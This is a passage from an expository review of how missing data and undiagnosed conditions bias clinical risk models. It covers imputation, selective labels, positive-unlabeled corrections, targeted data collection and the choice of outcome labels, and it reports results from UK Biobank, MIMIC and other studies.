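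The paper concludes that indicators also gave better calibration, but its results are less clear. On most days from the fifth to the twelfth, filling gaps with the median gave the closest match between the predicted and actual numbers of infections. All the models were also weak, scoring below 0.04 on a scale where 0 means no better than giving everyone the average risk and 1 means perfect.

The patients in Leuven were already in hospital with a catheter, so a missing blood test usually meant staff saw no need for one. An indicator works well in that situation. The study doesn't show what an indicator does when some patients lack a test because they could not reach a doctor. It also covers one hospital over two years, and Gao and colleagues warn that indicators can lose their value if staff start recording things differently.

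Developers also need more patients when the training data have gaps. Martin, Bladon and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations*, simulated 240 scenarios with ten inputs. The standard formula, which assumes complete data, gave a required sample size of 897 patients. With that many patients and complete data, a model had a 53 percent chance of acceptable calibration. When 40 to 60 percent of patients had at least one missing value, the chance fell below 40 percent with every imputation method tested. The predictions tended to be too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. In some scenarios, developers needed twice as many patients to compensate for the missing values.

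As a rough rule, Martin and colleagues suggest dividing the standard sample size by the share of patients with complete data. If 40 percent of patients have missing data, 897 patients becomes 1,495. They did not test missing indicators, which would presumably raise the number further because they add inputs. A group with few patients and sparse records would have the most trouble reaching the required sample size.

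### Imputation can favor one group over another

An imputation method can improve a model on average and make it worse for one group. Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, describe three ways in which gaps come to differ between groups:

- A group has less access to care, so it has fewer tests whatever its health.
- Doctors follow guidelines based on another group's symptoms, for example when they look for the signs of heart disease typical of men.
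- Doctors order a test only when they expect an abnormal result.

If the record shows which group a patient belongs to, the values in the first two cases are missing at random. In the third case they are missing not at random, because whether a value is missing depends on the value itself.

Developers often fill a gap with the average of the patient's own group, which seems fairer than using the average of everyone. Jeanselme and colleagues prove that this can make the filled-in values worse for the group it is supposed to help. Their result comes down to

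error for a group = (value filled in − true average of its missing values)² + variance of its missing values.

Suppose recorded blood pressures average 150 in one group and 135 across all patients. If doctors mainly measured members of the group who looked ill, the unmeasured members might have a true average of 130. Filling in their missing values with the group average would then be off by 20 points, and using the overall average would be off by only 5. If instead the sickest members never saw a doctor, the missing values might average 155, so the group average would be off by 5 points and the overall average by 20. The recorded data are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which method is fairer.

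To check whether this affects predictions, the researchers then simulated 100,000 people in a majority group and 1,000 in a minority group whose illness looked different, and deleted half of the values of one input in the affected patients. Every method gave about the same overall AUC, because the minority was only 1 percent of the population. But when poor access caused the gaps, filling them with the group average instead of the overall average raised the minority's AUC by more than 0.1. Indicators improved predictions for the minority when doctors tested only people they expected to have abnormal results, but made them worse when poor access caused the gaps.

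Results on real data were similar. Jeanselme and colleagues used records of 36,296 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database, to predict death within a week from the latest results of 67 laboratory tests. They chose death as the outcome partly because it doesn't depend on a doctor's diagnosis. Missing tests were informative, since patients who died had an average of 7.6 test orders on the first day, compared with 5.7 for survivors. Female, Black and publicly insured patients had fewer orders than others.

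| Method | AUC for all patients |
|---|---|
| Overall average | 0.745 |
| Multiple imputation | 0.736 |
| Multiple imputation with indicators | 0.785 |

Indicators gave a clear gain of 0.049 over the same imputation without them, several times larger than any difference in the Leuven study.

The researchers then assumed that a hospital could give priority care to the 30 percent of patients with the highest predicted risk, and counted how many of the patients who died the model had left out of that group. The model missed a smaller share of deaths among Black patients than among others when the researchers filled gaps with the overall average, but a larger share when they used the group's average. The AUC for all patients was almost the same with both methods, at 0.745 and 0.744, so a developer who looked only at AUC would have had no reason to prefer either.

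Indicators had mixed effects on the gaps between groups. Multiple imputation that used group membership and indicators produced the smallest AUC gap between Black and other patients, but the largest between publicly and privately insured patients. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the researchers tested the models on a tenth of the patients, about 3,600 people, and the number of Black patients in that sample who died within the week must have been small.

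Jeanselme and colleagues recommend training the same model with several imputation methods and comparing the results for each group. A hospital can do this with data it already has, and it is a reasonable precaution when the outcome is recorded as reliably as death. When the outcome is a diagnosis, the comparison has the same weakness as any other audit against recorded outcomes. Few developers check how their treatment of missing data affects their results. Jeanselme and colleagues cite a review in which 65 percent of machine-learning papers on clinical uses mentioned missing data, but only 24 percent examined how their handling of it affected the conclusions.

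### Gaps that look like answers

Imputation and indicators both require the developer to know where the gaps are, so neither works on silent gaps, such as a missing diagnosis code. In *Imputation of Unknown Missingness in Sparse Electronic Health Records* (2026), Han, Nassar and colleagues try to find these gaps. They work at Optum, which Wyden named as the developer of the cost-based score. Insurers and care providers often hold different codes for the same patient, so the researchers built a fuller record for each of 445,345 patients who appeared in both kinds of data. They then trained a neural network to reproduce the fuller record from the sparser one.

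For each of 993 diagnosis codes, the network estimates the probability that a "no" should be a "yes". If a patient has codes for obesity and high blood sugar but not diabetes, for example, it may estimate a high probability that the diabetes code is missing. It adds a code only if the probability passes a cutoff learned for that code, and it never removes existing codes.

Han and colleagues tested this by comparing the results with the fuller records of patients the network had not seen. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a method finds most of the real codes and few false ones. The unaltered sparse records scored 51.9 out of 100. Simpler neural networks raised this to about 62, and the new method to 65.5.

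The recovered codes improved predictions only slightly, however. The researchers used them to predict six common chronic diseases, eight other randomly chosen diagnoses, and, with data on 1.67 million patients, hospital readmission. The new method beat the alternatives by only about 0.5 percent, probably because the network infers missing codes from codes already in the record, which the prediction model can use directly. Treating every "no" as missing and filling it in with a standard method often made predictions worse than leaving the records alone.

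The method can restore a diagnosis that another provider made, because the fuller records contain it. It can't learn to find a disease that no doctor has diagnosed, since neither source has a code for it. The training data also include only people with insurance. And as Getzen and Long pointed out, entries tend to go missing together. A person whose diabetes is unrecorded because they rarely see a doctor may have no code for obesity or high blood sugar either, and the network would then have nothing from which to infer the diabetes.

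## Can models be corrected for diagnoses that were never made?

To correct for missed diagnoses, a developer has to change how the model learns from its label. This requires information or an assumption from outside the record, because the same recorded cases could occur with few missed diagnoses or many.

### Why the two simplest choices fail

When a label comes from a test, a developer can count untested patients as healthy or leave them out of the training data.

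The first choice makes a group that gets fewer tests look healthier than it is.

Leaving untested patients out avoids this error if the record contains everything about the illness that clinicians used when they chose whom to test, because tested and untested patients with the same record then have the same risk. But clinicians also act on impressions that nobody records.

Suppose doctors are looking for a heart condition that often doesn't show on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. They test nearly everyone with an abnormal ECG, but they test people with a normal ECG only when the symptoms are worrying.

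| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with the condition | 50 | 200 |
| Tested | 80, of whom 40 are ill | 900, of whom 180 are ill |
| Share ill among the tested | 50% | 20% |
| Share ill among the untested | 1% | 20% |

A model that uses only the ECG and is trained only on tested patients would predict a higher risk for patients with a normal ECG than for those with an abnormal one. The opposite is true among the untested patients, for whom the hospital needs the prediction.

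Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found this kind of reversal in real patients. They studied acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle. Doctors confirm it by passing a catheter into the heart's arteries, which they do for only a few of the people who come to an emergency department. The researchers trained three existing ECG models further on 2,437 visits that led to catheterization, to predict who would get a stent or bypass surgery. The models did well on other catheterized patients, with AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770.

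The researchers then applied the models to 65,854 visits in which the patient had neither catheterization nor a stress test. Nobody knew which of these patients had the syndrome, so the researchers counted major cardiac events in the next 30 days. The models' AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478, worse than chance.

They also trained models on particular forms of the syndrome, using about 17,000 patients from a hospital in Chongqing, China, who had all had the catheter test. Models trained on three kinds of heart attack still worked on the untested American patients, with AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709. A model trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUC of 0.310. Of the tenth of patients it scored highest, 5.7 percent had a cardiac event, compared with 34.3 percent of the tenth it scored lowest. A model trained on all the forms together had an AUC of 0.517, close to chance.

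Cardiac events are an imperfect substitute for the missing diagnosis. An ECG that shows another serious heart disease could lower the predicted chance of a stent while still indicating a high risk of an event, which would also produce AUCs below 0.5. But the differences between the forms fit the researchers' explanation, and their simulations reproduced the reversal.

### Weighting the patients who were tested

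Inverse-probability weighting treats tests the way the earlier correction treated clinic visits, so that patients whom clinicians rarely test count for more.

The weights become unreliable when testing is rare. If clinicians test 1 percent of a certain kind of patient, each tested patient stands for 100 people, and one positive result becomes 100 estimated cases. Weighting can't correct for patients whom clinicians never test or people who never visit. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, point out that such gaps arise easily when clinicians use a threshold, testing only patients with certain symptoms.

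Weighting also corrects only for reasons for testing that are in the record. In one of their simulations, Schubert and colleagues made testing depend on both the ECG signal and a clinical sign that the model could not see. A model trained on the tested patients had an AUC of 0.378 among the untested. Weights calculated from the ECG signal left it at 0.378. Weights calculated from the true testing probabilities, which included the effect of the hidden sign, raised it to 0.638, but a developer with real data doesn't have those probabilities.

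### Dividing by the recording rate

Positive-unlabeled learning treats recorded cases as true and everyone else as unknown. The standard version, which Charles Elkan and Keith Noto described in 2008, assumes that doctors record every case with the same probability, *c*. If a model estimates that a patient's chance of having a recorded diagnosis is *g*, the patient's chance of having the disease is *g* / *c*.

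In the earlier example, each of two groups of 1,000 people had 200 true cases, and the record included 160 of them in one group and 100 in the other. The pooled recording rate is 260 / 400, or 0.65.

| | Well-served group | Underserved group |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | 160 | 100 |
| Divided by the pooled rate of 0.65 | 246 | 154 |
| Divided by each group's own rate (0.8 and 0.5) | 200 | 200 |

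The pooled rate gives the right total of 400 cases, but the estimate for the well-served group is still 1.6 times the estimate for the underserved group. Dividing all patients' risks by the same number doesn't change their ranking, so a hospital with 500 places would still fill them from the well-served group.

Using a separate diagnosis rate for each group removes the gap, but these rates can't be estimated from the record. The 160 and 100 recorded cases are consistent with rates of 0.8 and 0.5 in two equally ill groups, but also with a rate of 0.65 in both groups if they are not equally ill. Jeong and colleagues note that methods that let the rate vary between patients must therefore restrict how it varies.

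A wrong rate does more damage when a clinic wants to find undiagnosed people. Among people without a recorded diagnosis, the probability of disease is

(*g* / *c* − *g*) / (1 − *g*),

which is the share of people who are unrecorded cases divided by the share who have no record. With the correct rates, this is 4.8 percent in the well-served group (40 of 840) and 11.1 percent in the underserved group (100 of 900). With the pooled rate, it is 10.3 percent and 6.0 percent, so the clinic would test the wrong group first.

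### Testing the correction with a measured rate

Jeong and colleagues used UK Biobank's blood tests to measure the recording rate and found that it varied widely. Among people with a diabetes-range result, 99 percent of those whose practice had given them the same test in the previous year already had a record of diabetes, compared with 39 percent of the others. Much of that difference probably comes from doctors monitoring patients they had already diagnosed.

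The researchers estimated each person's chance of being recorded from 115 inputs, such as age, visits and prescriptions, and used this estimate to correct a model trained on recorded diagnoses. The table shows how many unrecorded cases a clinic would find per 1,000 people tested if it tested the tenth of undiagnosed people with the highest scores. "Divided by rate" is *g* / *c*, and "full correction" is the formula for people without a record.

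| | Recorded label | Divided by rate | Full correction | Trained on blood tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, logistic regression | 15.6 | 16.0 | 18.2 | 20.5 |
| Diabetes, boosting | 15.7 | 16.0 | 16.1 | 19.4 |
| Kidney disease, logistic regression | 14.3 | 14.8 | 16.9 | 17.2 |
| Kidney disease, boosting | 14.3 | 14.7 | 16.6 | 17.4 |
| Anemia, logistic regression | 56.8 | 59.2 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
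| Anemia, boosting | 67.1 | 70.3 | 80.7 | 89.7 |

Dividing by the rate hardly helped, even though the rate varied from person to person. The full correction found clearly more cases in every row except diabetes with boosting. For kidney disease, and for anemia with logistic regression, it did about as well as training on the blood tests.

But the researchers needed everyone's blood tests to estimate the rate, and a developer who has those can train on them directly. The correction would be more useful if a few blood tests were enough. The researchers tested this with the results from a random tenth of the training participants. The corrected model still learned from everyone's recorded diagnoses, while a comparison model learned only from the blood tests in that tenth. The two did about equally well for diabetes and kidney disease, and the comparison model did better for anemia (66.1 cases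 per 1,000 compared with 61.6). The researchers tried only one random tenth and only logistic regression, but the results give little reason to prefer the correction.

### Estimating the outcomes of untested patients

Developers without independent measurements have to rely on assumptions about how clinicians test or how a disease develops. The resulting corrections are hard to check because nobody knows the true outcomes of untested patients. Researchers therefore usually test their methods on simulated gaps, which they create by inventing patients or hiding known results. Success in these tests shows that a method works when its assumptions hold, but not that they hold in a hospital.

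Chang and Wiens use expectation-maximization, a standard technique that alternates between estimating missing values and refitting a model. They assume that tests are accurate and that the record contains what is needed to predict the illness. A patient's group may influence whether clinicians order a test, but patients with the same record have the same risk in every group. The method has four steps:

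1. Train one model to predict illness, using only tested patients, and another to predict each patient's chance of being tested.
2. Label every tested patient with the real result and every untested patient with the first model's estimate.
3. Retrain the first model on these labels, with a penalty that lowers the estimates of untested patients whom clinicians usually test.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

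The penalty is meant to offset the advantage of a group that gets more tests. For each patient, the model in step 3 minimizes

*L*(*Q*, *ŷ*) + *Q* × *L*(*ỹ*, *ŷ* × *t̂*),

where *L* is the usual measure of how far a predicted probability is from a label, *Q* is the label from step 2, *ŷ* is the new estimate, *ỹ* is the recorded label and *t̂* is the chance of being tested. Take an untested patient whose label from step 2 is 30 percent. Considered alone, the formula would lower the estimate to about 24 percent if the chance of a test was 90 percent, and to about 29 percent if it was 10 percent. If the chance was zero, the estimate would stay at 30 percent, so the method can't learn anything about people whom clinicians never test.

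Under the method's assumptions, a model trained only on tested patients would also reach the right answer if it had enough data, so the method can help only when data are limited.

In the simulation that the paper describes in most detail, clinicians tested a quarter of the patients, and they tested the healthier group twice as often as the other. The researchers repeated it with different relationships between the record and the illness. The median AUC was 0.787 for their method, 0.815 for a model trained only on tested patients and 0.657 for one that counted untested patients as healthy. But their method's lowest AUC was 0.768, compared with 0.623 for the tested-only model. Among models with similar AUCs, their method's accuracy also differed less between the two groups, except among the most accurate models. The tested-only model was good enough when clinicians tested most patients, and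 every method left a large gap between the groups when they tested very few.

The researchers also predicted sepsis in 5,301 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III. About 90 percent of these patients had had a blood culture, so they treated the recorded labels as the truth and then hid some of them according to invented testing policies. Their method's median AUC was 0.620, compared with 0.633 for a model trained on all the labels and 0.593 for the best competing method. The task was evidently hard even with complete labels. The remaining 10 percent of patients had no culture and were counted as free of sepsis, which is the error the method is supposed to correct.

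### Adding facts about the disease and about doctors

Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, allow for things that doctors know and the record lacks. In their model,

- the patient's risk score is *r* = *Xβ* + *Z*, and
- the chance of a test depends on *αr* + *Xδ*.

*X* is the record, *Z* is what the doctor sees but nobody records, *α* is how strongly testing follows risk, and *δ* is how much each part of the record affects testing beyond its effect on risk. A negative *δ* for a group would indicate undertesting.

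Many combinations of these values fit the same data, so the researchers add two constraints. The prevalence constraint fixes the overall disease rate at a figure from an outside source, such as national statistics. The expertise constraint sets some *δ* values to zero. For example, the researchers suggest that a patient's height has no effect on whether doctors test for cancer, once risk is taken into account. In 200 simulated data sets, each constraint made nearly all the model's estimates more precise and more accurate.

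They then applied the model to breast cancer in 54,746 women aged 45 or under in UK Biobank. Over ten years, 51 percent had a mammogram, and 3 percent of those were diagnosed. The researchers set the overall rate at 2 percent, which implies a rate of roughly 1 percent among untested women. Without this constraint, the model estimated that cancer risk rises and then falls with age, which contradicts what is known about the disease. British screening starts at 50, so younger women who have a mammogram often have a particular reason to worry.

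The researchers also checked their predictions against outcomes in untested women who came to a later follow-up visit, a stronger test than a simulated gap. Among these women, 4.1 percent of the fifth with the highest predicted risk had cancer, compared with 1.6 percent of the fifth with the lowest. The AUC was 0.63, the same as among tested women and similar to that of established breast cancer models. This check is limited because women who return for follow-up may have better access to care than those who don't.

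Knowing the overall rate doesn't settle how illness is divided between groups. In the example with 2,000 people, a national rate of 20 percent would imply 400 cases and a pooled recording rate of 0.65. The split between groups has to come from the expertise constraint and the form of the equations. The researchers sensibly left *δ* free for race and deprivation, since access to care might affect testing. The estimates suggested that Black and Asian women were undertested, but there were too few of them for the model to rule out no difference.

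### Using how advanced the disease was at diagnosis

Some diseases get steadily worse without treatment, so the stage at which doctors diagnose them is a clue to how often doctors test for them. Suppose early disease has a 10 percent chance of becoming advanced in each six-month period. If doctors test 10 percent of one group's early cases in each period and 5 percent of another's, they will catch about 53 percent of the first group's cases early and 34 percent of the second's.

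Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, build on this with a hidden Markov model. In the model, each patient moves through three stages that nobody observes directly (no disease, early disease and late disease), and a test reveals the patient's current stage. The model uses test dates and results to estimate how fast the disease progresses and how often doctors test each group. The researchers then estimate who would have been diagnosed if doctors had tested everyone as often as a well-monitored reference group, and train an ordinary prediction model on these revised outcomes.

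The revised outcome is still a diagnosis, so the correction can at best make up for a group being underdiagnosed relative to the reference group. It doesn't recover cases that doctors would also miss in the reference group.

The method assumes that tests are accurate, that patients never return to an earlier stage, and that early disease becomes late disease at the same speed in every group. The last assumption matters most. If the second group's disease advanced at 21 percent per period instead of 10, doctors would catch about a third of its cases early even if they tested both groups equally often. The share found early therefore can't distinguish less frequent testing from faster progression.

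The researchers simulated 50,000 patients 200 times and measured the ratio of actual to predicted cases in the underdiagnosed group, which should be 1.

| Simulation | Ordinary model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 1.34 | 1.01 |
| Tests miss 10% of early and 5% of late cases | 1.33 | 1.20 |

When disease progressed faster in the underdiagnosed group, the corrected model predicted too many cases, with a ratio of 0.90. The second row is a concern because real tests do miss cases. In that row, the hidden Markov model also estimated a progression rate of 65 percent per period, when the true rate was 10 percent.

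On real data, the researchers predicted chronic kidney disease over five years in 123,460 UK Biobank participants. Doctors diagnosed 3,524 of them, about four in five of whom already had late disease. The odds of a urine test in a six-month period were about 10 times as high for participants with diabetes and almost 3 times as high for those with high blood pressure. Women had lower odds than men (odds ratio 0.69). Non-white participants and those from the most deprived areas had higher odds (1.49 and 1.11), which resembles the pattern for anemia in the same cohort. The researchers nonetheless defined the reference group as White men from less deprived areas with diabetes, high blood pressure and cardiovascular disease, so it wasn't the best-tested group in every respect.

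For people without diabetes, the ratio of actual to predicted cases improved from 1.55 to 1.01. But the "actual" cases included ones that the hidden Markov model had filled in, so the improvement shows that the final model learned the revised outcomes well, not that those outcomes were right. UK Biobank had measured these participants' kidney function from blood samples at enrollment, which would have allowed at least a partial check, but the method didn't use those measurements.

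### Borrowing outcomes from earlier patients

An outcome can also be missing because not enough time has passed. Soon after the COVID-19 pandemic began, a hospital that wanted to predict one-year mortality had complete outcomes only for patients from before the pandemic, when care was different. Yan treats this as a positive-unlabeled problem, in which recent patients who have died are known cases and the outcomes of the others are unknown.

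Her method starts with a neural network trained on the older patients, and then adjusts it for the recent ones in three ways:

- A second network tries to tell older patients from recent ones, and the main network learns to represent them so similarly that it can't.
- A third network does the same with older patients who did not have the outcome and recent patients whose outcome is unknown, while leaving room for hidden cases among the recent ones.
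- The main network also learns to give high risks to the recent patients known to have had the outcome.

Yan tested the method by hiding known outcomes. She used 20,000 emergency visits from 2018 as the older data and 20,000 from 2021 as the recent data, and hid all deaths more than 90 days after a visit, almost half of the year's total. The method's AUC for one-year mortality was 0.909, compared with 0.869 for a model trained only on the 2018 visits and 0.907 for one trained on the complete 2021 outcomes.

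The second test was to predict, when children were 18 months old, which of them would have a diagnosis such as autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder by five and a half. The older data came from children born in 2014 and the recent data from children born in 2017. The AUC was 0.813 with only the first six months of recent diagnoses, about 14 percent of the eventual total, and 0.818 with complete outcomes.

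The part of the method designed for hidden cases, which uses the third network, added little in either test. Most of the gain over simply making the two groups look alike came from the known cases, which also pushed the predicted risks too high. Yan therefore warns that a hospital may have to recalibrate the model before using it.

Both tests hid outcomes that would eventually have appeared in the record, and the older data supplied them. Deaths are recorded fairly reliably, but the children's outcomes were diagnoses, even in the data treated as complete. If a family can't get an appointment with a specialist, the child still has no diagnosis after five and a half years, and similar children in the older data also count as healthy.

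## Does collecting other data or predicting a different outcome work better?

If a child's family never got an appointment, a hospital cannot calculate the child's missing diagnosis from its records. It can collect the missing information by asking patients, linking its records to another organization's, or testing people. It can also train its model to predict an outcome that depends less on who sees a doctor.

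Collecting new data can help more than correcting existing records. In UK Biobank, blood tests from a tenth of the training participants were at least as useful as correcting everyone's recorded diagnoses.

### Asking patients and linking records

A questionnaire is probably the cheapest source of new data. Self-reported conditions raised the sensitivity of the All of Us diabetes model by 11 points among people with cost problems. The neural network of Han and colleagues improved predictions by only about half a percent over other methods. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so this comparison is only a rough guide. People who rarely see a doctor may also be the least likely to answer a questionnaire.

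Linked claims recover care that happened elsewhere, as the All of Us comparison showed, but they add nothing for people without insurance.

Some researchers have linked data from outside health care. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity*, a 2026 review, describes a model for predicting opioid overdose among 237,259 Medicaid members that improved modestly when its developers added human services and criminal justice data. Such data may include people who avoid clinics, but they are also subject to informative presence, because whether someone has an arrest record depends partly on where the police patrol.

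### Recovering values from the chart

A patient's chart may contain clues to a value missing from a data set. Lotspeich, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *On Using Large Language Models to Enhance Clinically-Driven Missing Data Recovery Algorithms*, looked for such clues among 1,000 adults who had recently started primary care at a hospital in North Carolina. They wanted to calculate an index of wear and tear on the body, the share of ten measurements that are unhealthy. On average, patients' data included six of the ten measurements.

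Clinicians wrote a list of 20 search terms for diagnoses that could stand in for a missing value. A diagnosis of diabetes, for example, would count as an unhealthy glycated hemoglobin value. Four reviewers then searched the charts of 100 patients, which took 100 hours. The researchers also wrote a program that searched the patients' diagnosis codes, and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to lengthen the list.

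| Search | Terms | Recovered, of 413 missing values |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers with the clinicians' list | 20 | 45 |
| Program with the clinicians' list | 20 | 51 |
| Program with the language model's own list | 656 | 3 |
| Program with a list the model built from the clinicians' examples | 950 | 55 |
| The same list after clinicians checked it | 79 | 45 |

The language model only proposed search terms and never read a patient's notes. It was nearly useless without the clinicians' examples. With the checked list, the program recovered 531 (13 percent) of the 4,009 values missing among all 1,000 patients, at almost no extra cost.

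Recovering more values isn't always better. Most of the recovered values were for C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation. In the 100 reviewed charts, the program with the checked list filled in 28 of these values, while the reviewers filled in only 10, partly because they judged some infections irrelevant. The program recovered at most 5 percent of the missing glycated hemoglobin values.

The method could also widen the gap between well-served and underserved patients. It can only change a missing value to "unhealthy", and only for someone with a relevant diagnosis code. If two people are equally ill and only one has seen a doctor often enough to collect codes, that person's index rises and the other's stays the same. Software that reads free-text notes could find facts that doctors wrote down but did not code, though only for patients who had a visit.

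### Choosing which blanks to check

A hospital can't verify every "no" in its records. In *Collecting data when missingness is unknown* (Conference on Health, Inference, and Learning, 2023), Wu, Dahlem and colleagues propose a way to spend a limited budget on check-ups, laboratory tests or chart reviews. They assume the hospital already has a model and can't retrain it.

For each unverified "no", their method calculates how much the patient's predicted risk would change if the answer were "yes". The patient's other unverified entries might also be wrong, so the method averages the change over the possible combinations of their values. It then picks the checks with the largest total change within the budget.

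The researchers tested this on emergency and intensive-care records from MIMIC-IV. They hid entries for 500 patients, revealed them one at a time, and measured the average improvement in the model's AUC along the way. The average improvement was larger than with checks in random order, by 74 percent for predicting death or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, 80 percent for transfer alone, and 91 percent for a return to the emergency department within 72 hours. These figures reflect how quickly the checks improve the model, since any order reaches the same AUC once every entry has been revealed.

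The test favored the method, which treats every unverified "no" as wrong. The researchers chose patients with many positive entries and then hid at least half of those entries on average, so a "no" was often wrong. In ordinary records, most "no" entries are right. Suppose a diabetes diagnosis would raise one patient's predicted risk by 10 points, but the chance that the patient has unrecorded diabetes is 2 percent. The expected change is 0.2 points. For another patient, unrecorded high blood pressure would add only 4 points but has a 30 percent chance, so the expected change is 1.2 points. The method would still check the first patient first, because it compares only the 10 points with the 4. Wu and colleagues suggest multiplying the change in risk by the probability of a missing diagnosis, but a hospital would have to estimate that probability from outside data.

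### Testing people regardless of apparent need

A random sample includes people whom no score would have selected, but testing one is expensive. Random testing in UK Biobank found 8 unrecorded cases of diabetes per 1,000 people, so a developer who needed 100 cases to train a model would have to test about 12,500 people. For anemia, at 30 per 1,000, the developer would have to test about 3,300.

A hospital could combine the two approaches. Suppose it has 10,000 patients without a diagnosis and can afford 1,000 tests. It gives 700 to the patients with the highest scores and 300 to patients drawn at random from the other 9,300, so each of the 300 represents 31 people. Weighting patients by their chance of being tested failed in earlier examples because doctors had unrecorded reasons for choosing whom to test, but here the hospital set the chances itself. If 3 of the 300 were ill, the estimate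 would be 93 cases among the 9,300, though with so few cases the true number could be from about 20 to 270.

More efficient designs have been proposed. In *Active Learning with Missing Not at Random Outcomes*, Mishler and colleagues (2023) choose whom to label next while accounting for differences between people whose outcomes are known and those whose outcomes are unknown. Their method did better than standard ones, but on general benchmark data sets.

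### Choosing an outcome that depends less on care

Changing the label can cost almost nothing if the hospital already holds a better one. In the 2019 study of the cost-based score, replacing total cost with chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected. A hospital considering another outcome can put four questions to it:

- Would the data show the outcome if it happened to someone without a regular doctor?
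- Does better access to care change the outcome only by changing health? The Oregon lottery gives a way to check. Insurance raised diabetes diagnoses without a detectable change in blood sugar, so a recorded diagnosis fails.
- Are people from different groups who have the same score equally ill by a measure that the model was not trained on?
- Can the program that will use the score change the outcome?

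The third question needs a trained model. The table gives rough answers to the others.

| Outcome | Visible without regular care | Access changes it only through health | Program can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | No | No | Partly |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | Mostly | Not entirely | Yes |
| Recorded chronic conditions | No | No | Hardly |
| Death | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
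| Result of a test offered to everyone | Yes, for those who accept | Yes | Depends on the illness |

Death scores well in the first two columns but is a poor measure of many needs. It is rare among younger people, and a model that predicts it may send nurses to patients they can no longer help much. The cost of emergencies is a suitable outcome for a program meant to prevent them, although insurance may also make people more willing to go to an emergency department.

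In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023), Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel advise measuring the true outcome in a subset of people if measuring it in everyone is too expensive. Even a sample too small to train a model can show which of several models works best.

### Leaving inputs out

The same paper shows that a model with a proxy label can improve when developers remove inputs. Let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y′* the proxy, *X* the other inputs and *Z* the input in question. If

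sign Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*) = −sign Cov(*Y′*, *Z* | *X*),

then a model trained on *Y′* predicts *Y* at least as well without *Z*, as measured by squared error. In words, *Z* should go if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is associated with a higher proxy and a lower true outcome, or the reverse. The proof assumes that the prediction is linear in *Z*. If the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise, more inputs can only help.

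The paper's main example is arrests, which depend on both crime and policing, but the number of past visits could behave the same way. Suppose two patients each have three recorded diagnoses, one after twelve visits and the other after two. The second patient probably has more undiagnosed illness, but the first will probably receive more diagnoses next year. A model trained on recorded diagnoses would use the visits to rank the first patient higher. If sicker people visit much more often, though, more visits may correctly indicate more illness, and only a measured sample can show which effect is stronger.

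Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on the artificial records released with the 2019 study. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with 128, which left out past spending, age, sex and race. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients and selected more Black patients at every program size tested. Because the smaller model left out past spending and demographics together, the test doesn't show which omission mattered. The chronic diseases were again counted from records.

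### The dispute over race as an input

*What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) reports that at least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity. Medical societies have removed it from formulas for lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after a cesarean. Two societies refused to remove it from calculators for chest surgery and bone fractures because they judged the loss of accuracy would be unfair to underserved groups.

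The best-known case for removing race corrections is *Hidden in Plain Sight — Reconsidering the Use of Race Correction in Clinical Algorithms*, in which Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) argue that they may direct more attention or resources to white patients. For example, according to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, a 2025 review, the old kidney formula raised Black patients' estimated kidney function by about 16 percent, on the conjecture that they had more muscle, and so delayed diagnoses and access to transplants. A Black patient with an uncorrected estimate of 55, below the usual threshold of 60 for kidney disease, would have got 64 with the correction.

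Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) make the opposite case in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*. They argue that a model without race gives a poorly recorded input the same weight for everyone. Their example is a family history of cancer. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* found that its availability in health records differed significantly by sex, race, ethnicity and language among 522,105 primary care patients. A blank may mean that no relative had cancer, that the patient didn't know or that nobody asked.

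They used survey answers from 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, most of them recruited at community health centers.

| | Black participants | White participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a family history of colorectal cancer | 5.9% | 8.4% |
| Did not know | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| Developed colorectal cancer within 10 years | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Odds ratio for cancer with a reported family history | 0.98 | 1.74 |

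A model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race and letting the effect of family history differ by race raised Black participants' share of the half with the highest predicted risk from 66.1 to 74.4 percent. The AUC among Black participants hardly changed, rising from 0.608 to 0.611.

Missing family history probably explains only part of this. Suppose that in each of two groups, 100 of every 1,000 people have a family history, which doubles their risk from 1 to 2 percent. If the data include 80 of those 100 histories in one group and 50 in the other, people with no recorded history have a risk of 1.02 percent in the first group and 1.05 percent in the second. A recorded history still almost doubles the risk in both. Family history would be as uninformative as it was for Black participants only if many reported histories were wrong or something else differed. Zink,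 Obermeyer and Pierson acknowledge that differences in screening, access to care and environment probably contribute to the higher risk.

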